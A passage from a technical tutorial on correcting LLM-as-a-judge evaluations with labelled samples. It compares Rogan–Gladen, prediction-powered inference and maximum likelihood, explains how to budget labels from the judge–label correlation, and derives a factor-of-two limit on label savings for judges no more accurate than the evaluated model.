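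Erdem also insists on collecting the fallible measurements before the accurate ones, because anyone who changed a fallible measurement to match the accurate one would make the fallible method look more accurate than it is.

Johnson and Kotz (1986), in *Estimation from Binomial Data with Classifiers of Known and Unknown Imperfections*, dropped the assumption that the reference method is perfect. If its error rates are known, the evaluator can apply the Rogan–Gladen step to the reference labels. For example, if 90% of a model's outputs are good, and experts wrongly reject 5% of good outputs and wrongly accept 5% of bad ones, they would mark 86% as good. The correction (0.86 + 0.95 − 1)/0.90 recovers 90%. To estimate the error rates of the method under test as well, Johnson and Kotz assume that the two methods err independently given the true label. They warn that wrong values for the reference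 method's error rates bias the results.

### What Rogan–Gladen leaves unused

The Rogan–Gladen estimate uses the labels only to measure the judge. It ignores the most direct evidence about the model, which is the share of labelled outputs that are good. Tenenbein's estimator uses both because it is a maximum likelihood estimate, meaning that it chooses the values of b, p and q that make the observed data most probable. A labelled output falls into one of four cells:

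- good and passed, with probability bp
- good and failed, with probability b(1 − p)
- bad and passed, with probability (1 − b)(1 − q)
- bad and failed, with probability (1 − b)q

An output labeled only by the judge has just a pass or fail verdict. The probability of each verdict is the sum of two cells, one for each possible true label. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the observations.

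Chen and colleagues compared these methods in January 2026. They proved that plain PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples for any judge that is better than chance but not perfect. They also proved that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, maximum likelihood is as precise in large samples as PPI with the best weight. For the running example, the large-sample formulas give:

| | Standard error | Labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
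|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.69 points | 124 |
| Plain PPI | 2.20 points | 186 |
| Labels alone | 2.12 points | 200 |
| Maximum likelihood, or PPI with the best weight | 1.67 points | 324 |

The last figure is the sum of 200 and 124, and Chen and colleagues' variance formulas imply that this always holds. The number of good outputs in the labelled sample carries no information about how often the judge errs on good or bad outputs. The labels-only estimate and the Rogan–Gladen estimate are therefore nearly uncorrelated in large samples, and their precisions add. In the draw above, weighting the two estimates (89.0% and 92.8%) by their precision gives 90.3%, within a tenth of a point of the tuned PPI estimate. A noisy Rogan–Gladen estimate is still useful if the evaluator combines it with the labels-only estimate instead of using it alone.

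### Simulations and real votes

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on simulated data. Each simulation had 2,000 outputs, of which about 20, 100 or 200 had labels. The true score ranged from 10% to 90%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity from 60% to 80%. All the corrected methods gave 90% intervals that contained the true score about 90% of the time or more. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 3 to 15 times as wide as those from tuned PPI, with the largest differences for the weakest judges. With 20 labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate was itself considerably biased.

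For real data, they used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They estimated how often Claude Opus 4 beat each of three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison had between 414 and 494 votes, and the methods saw a random tenth of them as labels. The results over 1,000 random splits, for intervals meant to contain the true win rate 90% of the time, were:

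| | Average width of the interval | How often it contained the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned PPI and maximum likelihood | 27–30 points | about 90% |
| Plain PPI | 35–44 points | slightly above 90% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 points | 100% |

An interval 96 points wide excludes almost nothing, so its perfect coverage means little. The judges were weak on this task, with an estimated J between 0.14 and 0.46, and even the best methods probably gained nothing from using them. An ordinary 90% interval computed from the same 41 to 49 votes, without any judge, would be at most 26 points wide.

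### When a corrected judge beats the labels alone

Despite its noise, Rogan–Gladen can beat the labels alone if the judge is good enough. Lee and colleagues worked out how good in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which uses the formula as its main correction. They compared two ways of using the same number of labels: averaging them, or using them to measure p and q and then correcting an unlimited number of verdicts. In large samples the corrected judge has the lower variance if

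b(1 − b) > [b·p(1 − p) + (1 − b)·q(1 − q)] / J²

When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85.4% for the corrected judge to beat the labels alone, and just above that threshold it does so only for models with a true score near 50%. If both are 90%, the true score must lie between 17% and 83%. The model in the running example is outside this range, and a judge would need a sensitivity and specificity of about 93% to beat the labels alone on it.

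Labels are harder to replace with a judge when the model being evaluated is accurate, because its labels vary little. The variance of a single label is 0.09 at a true score of 90%, compared with 0.25 at 50%, so an estimate from the labels alone is already fairly precise.

The condition is equivalent to K > ½. With unlimited verdicts, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is worth nK/(1 − K) labels, which exceeds n only if K is above ½. At K = ½, tuned PPI would double the value of the labels. Dorner and colleagues proved that K cannot exceed ½ for a judge no more accurate than the model it grades. With such a judge, using Rogan–Gladen is at best as good as ignoring the judge.

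Lee and colleagues then checked whether seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, met the condition. On Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B, an early open model, and other models, none of the seven met it for any true score. Stronger judges came closer, and Claude Opus 4.6 nearly met it. GPT-4.1-mini, which failed on Chatbot Arena, met the condition when estimating GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval, another collection of human preferences. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from a judge's general reputation whether it will meet the condition on a given task.

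The best available models are now more capable than all seven judges. But a better judge may not close the whole gap on Chatbot Arena, because each label is one person's preference. Zheng and colleagues found that two humans agreed on about 80% of such comparisons, and no judge can predict disagreements that depend on who happened to vote.

### Correction can make a ranking worse

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the correction restores the order of six models on Chatbot Arena. They used a random part of the votes to measure each judge's error rates and the rest to compute win rates, repeating this 100 times. The table gives the share of repeats in which the full ranking was correct.

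| Judge | Votes used to measure error rates | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw verdicts already ranked the models well. Correcting them with only 10% of the votes removed a bias that had little effect on the ranking, but added enough noise to make the ranking much worse. With 40% of the votes, the correction helped. An evaluator who needs only a ranking should therefore check whether the differences in bias between models are larger than the noise the correction adds.

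Choosing how many good and bad outputs to label can reduce this noise a little. Sensitivity depends only on good outputs and specificity only on bad ones, so Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot sample and then dividing the remaining labels unequally between the two groups. In their simulations, this gave shorter intervals than an even split. For the running example, their approximate rule would assign 164 labels to good outputs and 36 to bad ones, giving a standard error of 2.75 points. That is lower than the 3.4 points from an even split but slightly higher than the 2.69 from a random sample, which would contain about 180 good and 20 bad outputs. Evaluators also usually have to label an output to learn whether it is good, so the method is mainly useful when a collection of labelled outputs already exists.

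### When the true score changes

Rogan–Gladen's one advantage over PPI is that it stays correct when the labelled outputs have a different true score from the judge-only outputs, provided that p and q are the same for both. If only half of the labelled outputs in the running example were good, PPI would leave the score at 82%. The evaluator would still find p = q = 0.9, so the Rogan–Gladen formula would give the correct 90%.

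Lee and colleagues simulated this problem using a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The true score was 50% on the judge-only outputs and between 25% and 75% on the labelled ones. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout. At the two extremes, plain PPI is off by 10 points, and the labels alone are off by 25.

The method instead assumes that the judge's error rates stay constant, but these may also change. A judge that misses subtle mistakes will have lower specificity on outputs whose mistakes are mostly subtle. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups of outputs, such as short and long answers, and correcting each group before averaging. Each group then needs enough labelled outputs, both good and bad.

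*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how hard this assumption can be to check. It compares human and AI peer reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, using an AI classifier to identify similar pairs of review items. On labelled pairs, the classifier correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs. The study uses these rates in a Rogan–Gladen correction for 65,704 pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs from two human reviewers, and the study acknowledges that it has not tested whether the error rates hold for such pairs.

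Such an error matters most when the thing being counted is rare. If the classifier marked 5% of human pairs as similar, the formula would give a true share of 2.2%. But if its specificity on human pairs were 95% instead of 97%, false positives would account for all 5%, and the true share would be zero. The confidence intervals include chance errors in the measured rates but not this risk, because they assume that the rates are the same for all kinds of pairs. Using error rates measured on one evaluated model to correct results for another raises the same problem.

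### Bounds on the judge's error rates

An evaluator may have some idea of how reliable a judge is before collecting any labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposed using this knowledge through constrained maximum likelihood, which fits b, p and q together as before but restricts p and q to given bounds.

To see how much such knowledge could be worth, they first analysed the extreme case in which the evaluator knows both error rates exactly. The variance is then

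[b(1 − b)/n] / (1 + KN/n) = b(1 − b)/(n + KN)

Each judge-only verdict is worth K labels. In the running example, 10,000 verdicts add the equivalent of about 3,900 labels to the original 200, and the standard error falls from 1.67 points to 0.47. Almost all the uncertainty in the ordinary estimate comes from not knowing the judge's error rates.

Small mistakes in the assumed error rates can bias the estimate substantially. According to Shen and colleagues' bias formula, assuming a sensitivity of 92% when it is really 90% would make the estimate about 2.1 points too low. This bias is as large as the standard error from the 200 labels alone, and more verdicts would not reduce it. The same mistake in the specificity would shift the estimate by only about 0.2 points, because few of this model's outputs are bad. To beat tuned PPI, which needs no such assumption, the evaluator would have to know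 the sensitivity to within about 1.5 points. Estimating it from the 200 labels gives a standard error of 2.2 points, so the evaluator would need a larger or better source.

In their experiments, Shen and colleagues calculate the bounds from the labelled sample rather than an outside source, as the range that contains each error rate with 75% probability given the labels. Such bounds add no information. Ordinary maximum likelihood is already as precise as possible in large samples, so the bounds can help only by stabilising the fit when labels are few, and they also introduce a small bias. Often they don't change the estimate. In the draw above, the joint fit gives a sensitivity of 89.5% and a specificity of 89.2%. Both are within their bounds (about 84% to 90% for sensitivity), so the constrained estimate would still be 90.4%.

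The measured gains are correspondingly modest. On toxic-comment classification and on a dataset of safe and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with tuned PPI and similar methods, roughly the same as having 10% more labels. Fitting separate error rates for three groups of outputs, divided by the judge's confidence, reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest with few labels. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only fixed values for the error rates, not bounds calculated from the same labels as the estimate.

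## Predicting how many labels a judge will save

The number of labels a judge can save with tuned PPI depends mainly on the judge–label correlation, ρ, which is the Pearson correlation between verdict and label over the evaluated model's outputs. It is 1 if every verdict matches its label, and 0 if the judge passes good and bad outputs at the same rate.

### The savings factor

Putting the best weight λ* into the variance formula for PPI gives

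variance = [b(1 − b)/n] × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)]

Without a judge, n labels have a variance of b(1 − b)/n. Dividing that by the variance with the judge gives the label-savings factor, τ, which is how many times more labels a labels-only estimate would need for the same precision:

τ = 1 / [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)]

With unlimited verdicts, n/N goes to zero and τ reaches its ceiling, 1/(1 − ρ²). In the running example, ρ is 0.62 and ρ² is 0.39, so the ceiling is 1.64. With 10,000 judge-only outputs, τ is 1.62.

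| ρ | ρ² | τ with one judge-only output per label | τ with ten per label | τ with unlimited verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.32 | 1.80 | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.68 | 3.79 | 5.26 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.82 | 5.57 | 10.26 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for when verdicts are plentiful. The share of labels saved at a given precision is about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves only about a quarter of the labels. In the running example, 123 labels plus the judge's verdicts would give the same precision as 200 labels alone.

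The rule predicts too few labels when verdicts are scarce. One of their examples estimates the difference between the shares of two types of pancreatic cell, which takes 785 hand-labelled cells without a classifier. Under the rule, a classifier with a ρ² of 0.97 should cut this to about 24. But with only 500 further cells to classify, the study still needs 325 labels. Even with a perfect classifier it would need 285, because the estimate requires at least 785 cells in total.

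### Why more verdicts cannot make up for a weak correlation

In the running example, the judge fails 18% of the outputs, and half of those are good. Unlimited verdicts would determine the 18% exactly, but only labels can show whether 50% or 40% of the failed outputs are good. A random sample of 200 labeled outputs contains about 36 that the judge failed, so the estimate of this share has a standard error of about 8 points. That contributes 1.5 points to the standard error of the score. The total with unlimited verdicts is 1.66 points, so most of it comes from having only about 36 labels on failed outputs.

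In simulations by Chen, Guo and Li, the gain from extra predictions levelled off at about 10 to 20 unlabelled cases per label. With a very good judge, verdicts beyond that number are still useful. At a correlation of 0.95, ten verdicts per label give a savings factor of 5.6, little more than half the ceiling.

### No unbiased correction does better

Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased formula can get more out of the same data when verdicts are pass-or-fail and labels are drawn at random. Their proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, which sets a minimum variance for any unbiased estimator. The bound comes from the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the probability of the data changes when an unknown quantity, here the true score, changes. If that probability hardly changes, no unbiased formula can estimate the true score precisely.

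The data depend on three unknowns: the true score b, the sensitivity p and the specificity q. Dorner and colleagues added up the information from the n labelled outputs and the N judge-only ones, and inverted the resulting three-by-three matrix with computer algebra. The minimum variance for b equals the variance of PPI with the best weight.

The same result follows by hand from a different choice of unknowns: the judge's pass rate V, the share g of passed outputs that are good, and the share h of failed outputs that are good. The true score is then Vg + (1 − V)h. All n + N outputs have a verdict and help to estimate V, but only the n labelled outputs help to estimate g and h. The information about the three does not overlap, so the best possible variance for each is the ordinary variance of a share. Combining them gives a minimum variance for the true score of

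b(1 − b) × [ρ²/(n + N) + (1 − ρ²)/n]

This is Tenenbein's formula from 1970, with ρ² in place of K. Extra verdicts shrink only the term with n + N in it.

The theorem applies to unbiased methods, meaning those that are correct on average whatever the values of b, p and q. This excludes methods that rely on outside knowledge of the judge, such as error rates carried over from another model. Those methods can beat the minimum if that knowledge is correct. Strictly speaking, the theorem also excludes PPI with a weight fitted to the same labels, because it has a small bias.

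The theorem assumes that the outputs to be labeled are drawn at random, so neither the judge's verdicts nor anything else about the outputs can influence which ones get a label. It therefore does not cover an evaluator who labels a larger share of the outputs the judge failed, where most of the uncertainty lies. Dorner and colleagues did not state this condition when they published the theorem at the ICLR conference in 2025, but a later version added it. The theorem also treats the judge as a black box, so it does not cover estimators that predict labels from the prompts themselves, for instance from their topic or length.

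### Agreement does not predict savings

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the squared correlation depends on the true score, the judge's pass rate V and Youden's J (p + q − 1):

ρ² = b(1 − b)J² / [V(1 − V)]

The three judges below all agree with the labels on 90% of the outputs of a model that is right 90% of the time:

| Judge | p | q | Judge bias | J | ρ² | Ceiling on τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
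| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.45 | +1 point | 0.40 | 0.18 | 1.21 |
| Running example | 0.90 | 0.90 | −8 points | 0.80 | 0.39 | 1.64 |
| Strict | 0.889 | 1 | −10 points | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.80 |

The lenient judge has the smallest bias but saves the fewest labels. Out of 1,000 outputs, it passes 910, including 55 bad ones, and labels are needed to estimate how many of the passed outputs are bad. The strict judge never passes a bad output, so the only uncertainty is in the 200 outputs it fails. Half of those failures are wrong, which gives the strict judge a large bias, but the correction removes it.

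An unbiased judge can still be worthless. Suppose a model is right 94.7% of the time and a judge ignores its answers, passing 94.7% of them at random. The judge's average score equals the model's accuracy, and the judge agrees with the labels 90% of the time, but its correlation with them is zero. Dorner and colleagues proved that such a case exists for every agreement rate from 50% to just below 100%. The evaluator can benefit from the lack of bias only by knowing about it, and checking this judge for bias takes as many labels as measuring the model's score directly.

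They propose balanced agreement instead, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity, (p + q)/2. It is 50% for any judge that passes good and bad outputs equally often, so a lenient judge cannot score well just because most outputs are good. Since J is twice the balanced agreement minus one, their bounds for a judge better than chance are

4b(1 − b)J² ≤ ρ² ≤ J

The lower bound follows from the formula above, because V(1 − V) is at most ¼. In the running example, balanced agreement is 90% and J is 0.8, so ρ² must lie between 0.23 and 0.80, which puts the ceiling on τ between 1.3 and 5. The actual value, 1.64, is near the bottom of this range. The judges that Dorner and colleagues tested were also much closer to the lower bound.

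The upper bound is useful for ruling out judges. The lenient judges that Jain and colleagues described have a J of 0.21, so they can save at most 21% of the labels on any model. On a model that is right 90% of the time, they would save about 7%.

Balanced agreement alone doesn't predict how many labels a judge will save, because the lower bound falls as the model's score approaches 100%. With sensitivity and specificity fixed at 90%, the ceiling on τ is 2.78 for a model with a true score of 50%, 1.64 at 90%, 1.21 at 97% and 1.07 at 99%. When bad outputs are rare, a judge that wrongly fails even a small share of good outputs can produce more wrong fails than correct ones. Chen, Guo and Li had this problem with skin images, only 1.8% of which showed melanoma. Their best classifier ranked a melanoma above a harmless image 83% of the time, yet it cut the required labels only from 1,334 to 1,296.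 A safety test in which the model misbehaves on 1% of prompts has the same problem.

### Budgeting from a pilot

Neither agreement nor a judge's reputation predicts the savings, so the evaluator has to measure ρ on the model being evaluated. Suppose the evaluator in the running example wants a 95% interval of ±3 points and has 10,000 judge-only outputs.

1. **Find the cost without a judge.** The target standard error is 3/1.96, or 1.53 points. The number of labels needed is m = b(1 − b)/0.0153², about 384, using a rough guess of 90% for the true score.
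2. **Label a random pilot sample and run the judge on it.** Suppose that out of 100 outputs, 90 are good and 10 are bad, and the judge wrongly fails 9 and wrongly passes 1.
3. **Estimate ρ with an interval.** The estimate is 0.62, with a standard error of about 0.10, so the interval runs from roughly 0.43 to 0.82.
4. **Compute the labels needed with the judge.** The formula below gives 238 labels at the estimated correlation, 317 at the lower end of the interval and 127 at the upper end.
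5. **Compare the savings with the cost of running the judge.** The best guess is a saving of 146 labels, and the pessimistic one is 67.

The formula in step 4 comes from Chen, Guo and Li, and simplifies to

n = ½ × [m − N + √((m − N)² + 4mN(1 − ρ²))]

The formula was derived for studies that test for a difference. Detecting a difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level requires a standard error equal to the difference divided by 2.8, and the remaining steps are the same. In the paper's simulations, the formula predicted power well, but slightly overestimated it for accurate predictors with about 20 labels.

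For the interval in step 3, the textbook method is Fisher's transformation, which assumes bell-shaped data and would give 0.49 to 0.73 here. That is much too narrow, because the estimate depends heavily on how the judge rates only 10 bad outputs. Bootstrapping is safer if the pilot contains more than a handful of bad outputs. The evaluator redraws the pilot outputs many times with replacement, recomputes ρ each time, and takes the range of the middle 95%. The interval's width is a reason to plan with its lower end. If the judge turns out to be better than that, the final estimate will be more precise than planned.

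The pilot labels count towards the total, as long as the evaluator drew them at random and does not change the judge after looking at them. Before any pilot, the evaluator can make a rough plan from the judge's published sensitivity and specificity and a guess at the true score. Arawjo suggests trying a range of plausible correlations at that stage.

### When a judge is worth running

Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if ρ² is below about 0.2. These thresholds come from simulated tests with 1,000 outputs. At a ρ² of 0.4, the judge multiplied the effective number of labels by 1.57 on average and by 1.36 in the worst case. At 0.2, the worst-case multiplier was 1.06, and at 0.6 the multiplier was about 2.3. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the thresholds correspond to Cohen's kappa values of about 0.6 and 0.43, where kappa is a common measure of agreement corrected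 for chance. The judge in the running example, with a ρ² of 0.39 and a kappa of 0.59, is just below the recommended level.

A judge's verdicts need the correction even when its kappa is good. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a significance test on the raw verdicts of a judge with a kappa of 0.81 had a false positive rate of about 37%.

The lower threshold is a judgement about whether the savings are worth the effort, so it can change with the price of a label. If an expert label costs $100 and the evaluation needs 400 of them, a judge with a ρ² of 0.2 could save about $8,000, which may well exceed the cost of the judge calls.

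With very few labels, there is also a statistical minimum for the correlation between verdicts and labels, because the evaluator has to estimate the tuning weight from those same labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated this minimum exactly, assuming unlimited verdicts. If labels and verdicts follow a bell curve, tuned PPI beats the labels alone only when the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 102. For yes-or-no labels, the minimum depends on the judge's error rates. Over one plausible range of these rates, tuned PPI was always the best method with 50 labels, but no single method was always best with 20. An evaluator who follows Arawjo's advice, with at least 30 labels and a correlation above 0.45 (a ρ² of 0.2), should normally be above the minimum.

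Results for recent judges imply limits on the savings factor τ. The highest J that Chen, Lu and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena votes was 0.46, which limits τ to 1.85. For the seven judges that failed Lee and colleagues' condition on such votes, τ could be at most 2.

A more expensive judge does not always correlate better with the ground-truth labels. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often Chatbot Arena users preferred Claude 2.1 to a version of GPT-4. Gemini 2.5 Pro, run without its reasoning mode, correlated no better with the human votes than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. On another task, detecting errors in mathematical proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation with the labels rose as it reasoned for longer, up to about 500 words, although its bias did not generally shrink.

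### Do panels of judges raise the correlation?

If one judge is too weak, an evaluator might combine several, but this works well only if the judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. For 1,000 items from each of three datasets, the models judged what follows from a short text, such as whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Each item had been labeled by 100 people, and the majority label was taken as correct.

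For each pair of judges, Kohli computed the correlation between their errors and then converted the average correlation, r, into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

On the main dataset, r was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. The other two datasets gave 2.4 and 2.5, and a test in which judges chose the better of two chatbot answers gave 2.0. With r at 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones.

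The panel's majority vote was hardly ever better than its best member:

| Dataset | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (chatbot answers) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Mixing judges from different companies helped little. The average error correlation was 0.39 between model families and 0.44 within them. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or using a standard statistical method for combining unreliable annotators, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges.

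However, Kohli measured the accuracy of majority votes, and the savings factor depends on how strongly the verdicts correlate with the labels. A majority vote discards how divided the panel was, even though the panel was right on 91% of the items in the main dataset where all nine judges agreed and only 63% of the rest. An evaluator can keep this information by using the share of judges that pass an output as a graded verdict.

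Suppose nine judges all have the error rates of the running example, and their errors correlate at 0.39. Replacing a single judge's verdict with the share of the nine that pass an item raises ρ² from 0.39 to 0.58, and the ceiling on τ from 1.64 to 2.4. If their errors were independent, the ceiling would be 6.8. So a panel of equally good judges can be worthwhile, but shared mistakes remove most of the benefit it would have with independent errors. The calculation assumes that these judges, which are right 90% of the time, share errors to the same degree as Kohli's, which were wrong on about a third of the items in the main dataset.

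If one judge is clearly better than the others, a simple average can dilute its contribution. PPI can instead give each judge its own weight, fitted to the labels. Cowen-Breen and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on the Chatbot Arena votes, using 250 labels. When they could afford many judge calls, the two judges together gave a more precise estimate than either alone, even though Pro was no better than Flash individually. Each additional weight must be estimated from the labels, so a pilot of 100 labels is too small to tune nine weights reliably. Kohli's method of weighting judges by their error correlations was similarly unstable. It helped on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

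A cheaper alternative is to ask one judge the same question several times. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) averages eight scores from the same model for each response, which reduces the random variation in the score. Averaging cannot remove the mistakes the judge makes every time, so it raises the correlation only to the extent that the judge's scores vary between runs.

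## The factor-of-two limit for judges no more accurate than the model

Normally an evaluator has to measure the judge–label correlation to know what a judge can save. In one common case, two simpler quantities already set a limit. A newly released model may be better than every model available to grade it, so that the judge agrees with the ground truth no more often than the evaluated model is right. For this case, Dorner and colleagues proved that

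if 0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5 and τ ≤ 2

The limit on τ follows from the limit on ρ², because τ cannot exceed 1/(1 − ρ²). This limit on τ holds no matter how many verdicts the judge gives, and for every unbiased way of combining them with randomly drawn labels. An evaluator who needs 400 labels without a judge still needs at least 200 with a judge no more accurate than the model. The theorem also applies to crowdworkers whose majority vote is less accurate than the evaluated model.

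A judge that passes every output has agreement b, because it is right on every good output and wrong on every bad one. Failing an output instead of passing it raises agreement if the output is bad and lowers it if the output is good. So the condition that agreement is at most b holds exactly when at least half of the outputs the judge fails are good.

The evaluator can use this as a quick check on a pilot sample. In the earlier draw of 200 labels, the judge rejected 42 outputs, of which 22 were good. That suggests the limit applies to this judge, although 42 rejected outputs are only weak evidence. In the running example, the true share of rejected outputs that are good is exactly one half, because agreement and b are both 90%.

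### The proof

Dorner and colleagues first proved the theorem with calculus, by finding the values of b, q and agreement that maximize ρ². They also gave a proof for judges that output probabilities, and a version of it proves the pass-or-fail case in a few lines.

1. Replace each verdict with r, the share of outputs with that verdict that are good. In the running example, r is 0.988 for a pass and 0.5 for a fail. Scores like these are called calibrated. With only two possible verdicts, the replacement leaves ρ² unchanged.

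2. Define the soft agreement, SO, as the average probability that the score r assigns to the true label. A good output contributes r and a bad one contributes 1 − r. Among outputs with score r, a share r is good, so

   SO = average of [r² + (1 − r)²] = 1 − 2 × average of r(1 − r)

3. The quantity r(1 − r) is the variance of the label among outputs with the same score, which is the uncertainty that remains once the verdict is known. The total variance of the label is b(1 − b). The share of it that the verdict leaves unexplained is 1 − ρ², so

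   1 − ρ² = average of r(1 − r) / [b(1 − b)] = (1 − SO) / [2b(1 − b)]

4. Under the theorem's condition, r is at least one half for both verdicts. For fails, this is the condition itself. For passes, it follows because at most half of the fails are correct, so an overall agreement of one half requires at least half of the passes to be correct.

5. If r is at least one half, then 2r(1 − r) is at least 1 − r. Averaging both sides over all outputs gives 1 − SO ≥ 1 − b. Putting this into step 3 gives

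   1 − ρ² ≥ (1 − b) / [2b(1 − b)] = 1/(2b), and therefore τ ≤ 2b

This limit is slightly stronger than the factor of two because b is below 1 for any model that makes mistakes. In the running example, the limit is 1.8. The soft agreement is 0.890, so 1 − ρ² = 0.110/0.18 ≈ 0.61, and the ceiling on τ is 1.64, as before.

### A judge that reaches the limit

The two sides of step 5 are equal only if r is 1 or one half for each verdict. A judge therefore reaches the limit if it never passes a bad output and exactly half of the outputs it fails are bad. The strict judge from the previous section's comparison of three judges with 90% agreement meets both conditions.

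| True score b | Limit on τ | Largest share of labels saved | Sensitivity of the judge that reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 17% | 33% |
| 75% | 1.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 44% | 89% |
| 99% | 1.98 | 49% | 99% |

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, so 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad. The best judge that is no more accurate than the model also makes 100 mistakes. It marks 200 outputs as bad, of which 100 are actually good, and the 800 it passes are all good. Labels for the 200 marked outputs have the largest possible variance, 0.25, because half of those outputs are good and half are bad. Labels for the other 800 have no variance, so the average variance over all outputs is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Without the judge, the variance is 0.09, which is 1.8 times as large.

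Improving the judge does not help if the evaluated model improves just as much, because what matters is the number of judge mistakes per model mistake. If the model and the judge are both right 99% of the time, each makes 10 mistakes per 1,000 outputs. Even the best such judge, which catches all 10 bad outputs, also marks 10 good ones as bad, so it is wrong about half of the 20 outputs it marks as bad.

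The limit is well below two for models with middling scores. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises dropping a judge below 0.2. For a judge no more accurate than the model, ρ² is at most 1 − 1/(2b), where b is the model's true score. Such a judge can reach 0.4 only if the model's true score is at least 83%, and 0.2 only if it is at least 62.5%. If a new model scores 60%, a judge that agrees with the labels at most 60% of the time is not worth running by that standard.

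In the earlier budgeting example, a 95% interval of ±3 points required 384 labels without a judge. No judge with agreement of 90% or less could reduce that number below about 213, even with unlimited verdicts.

### Judges that make fewer mistakes than the model, or more

Dorner and colleagues extended the theorem to judges that are somewhat better than the evaluated model. Suppose the judge disagrees with the labels on at least ε(1 − b) of the outputs, where ε is between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.5, for instance, it makes at least half as many mistakes as the model. If agreement and b are both at least one half, then

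τ ≤ 2/ε

so a judge with half the model's error rate can save at most three quarters of the labels. The limit again follows from step 3, with 1 − SO at least ε(1 − b) instead of 1 − b.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, a sharper limit is available. With b at least one half and a given number of mistakes, the most informative judge makes only wrong fails. Its passes are then all correct, and its fails contain ε good outputs for every bad one. Working out the variance as above gives

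τ ≤ b(1 + 1/ε)

If the true score is 90% and the judge has half the model's error rate, this is 2.7, well below 4. The formula also covers judges that are worse than the model, as long as they agree with the ground truth at least half the time. A judge that makes twice as many mistakes as this model can save at most a quarter of the labels (τ = 1.35). To replace nine labels out of ten, a judge could disagree with the ground truth on only about 1% of outputs, a tenth of the model's error rate.

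### Probabilities instead of verdicts

A judge that gives only a pass or a fail discards information about its confidence. Probability scores can recover some of this information, but the proof still applies. The score r is now the share of good outputs at each level of the judge's score, and τ is at most 2b whenever SO is at most b. This holds if bad outputs don't outnumber good ones at any score.

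For graded scores, Dorner and colleagues proved the limit only for tuned PPI. Their argument that no other unbiased estimator does better requires describing the data with three numbers, b, p and q, so it doesn't extend to continuous scores, which can have any distribution. But their proof for tuned PPI bounds the correlation between the label and r, which is at least as high as the correlation between the label and the raw score. The limit therefore also applies to the method of Chen and colleagues that replaces each grade with its expected label.

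A panel of judges counts as a single judge with a graded score, so combining judges that are each subject to the limit can exceed it. For nine judges with the error rates of the running example, scoring each output by the share of judges that pass it gives a calculated ceiling of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for each judge alone. Outputs that most of the nine fail are more likely to be bad than good, which isn't true of the outputs that a given judge fails. The gain depends on the judges making different mistakes, and the panel that Kohli tested was worth only about two independent judges.

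### When the model is right wherever the judge is

The limit drops sharply if the model correctly answers every question that the judge does. This is the situation that reversed the ranking in the first section, where the judge's own answers served as the key. With two possible answers per question, such a judge passes all the model's wrong answers and fails only correct ones. Writing a for the judge's accuracy,

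ρ² = (b − a)(1 − b) / [b(1 − b + a)]

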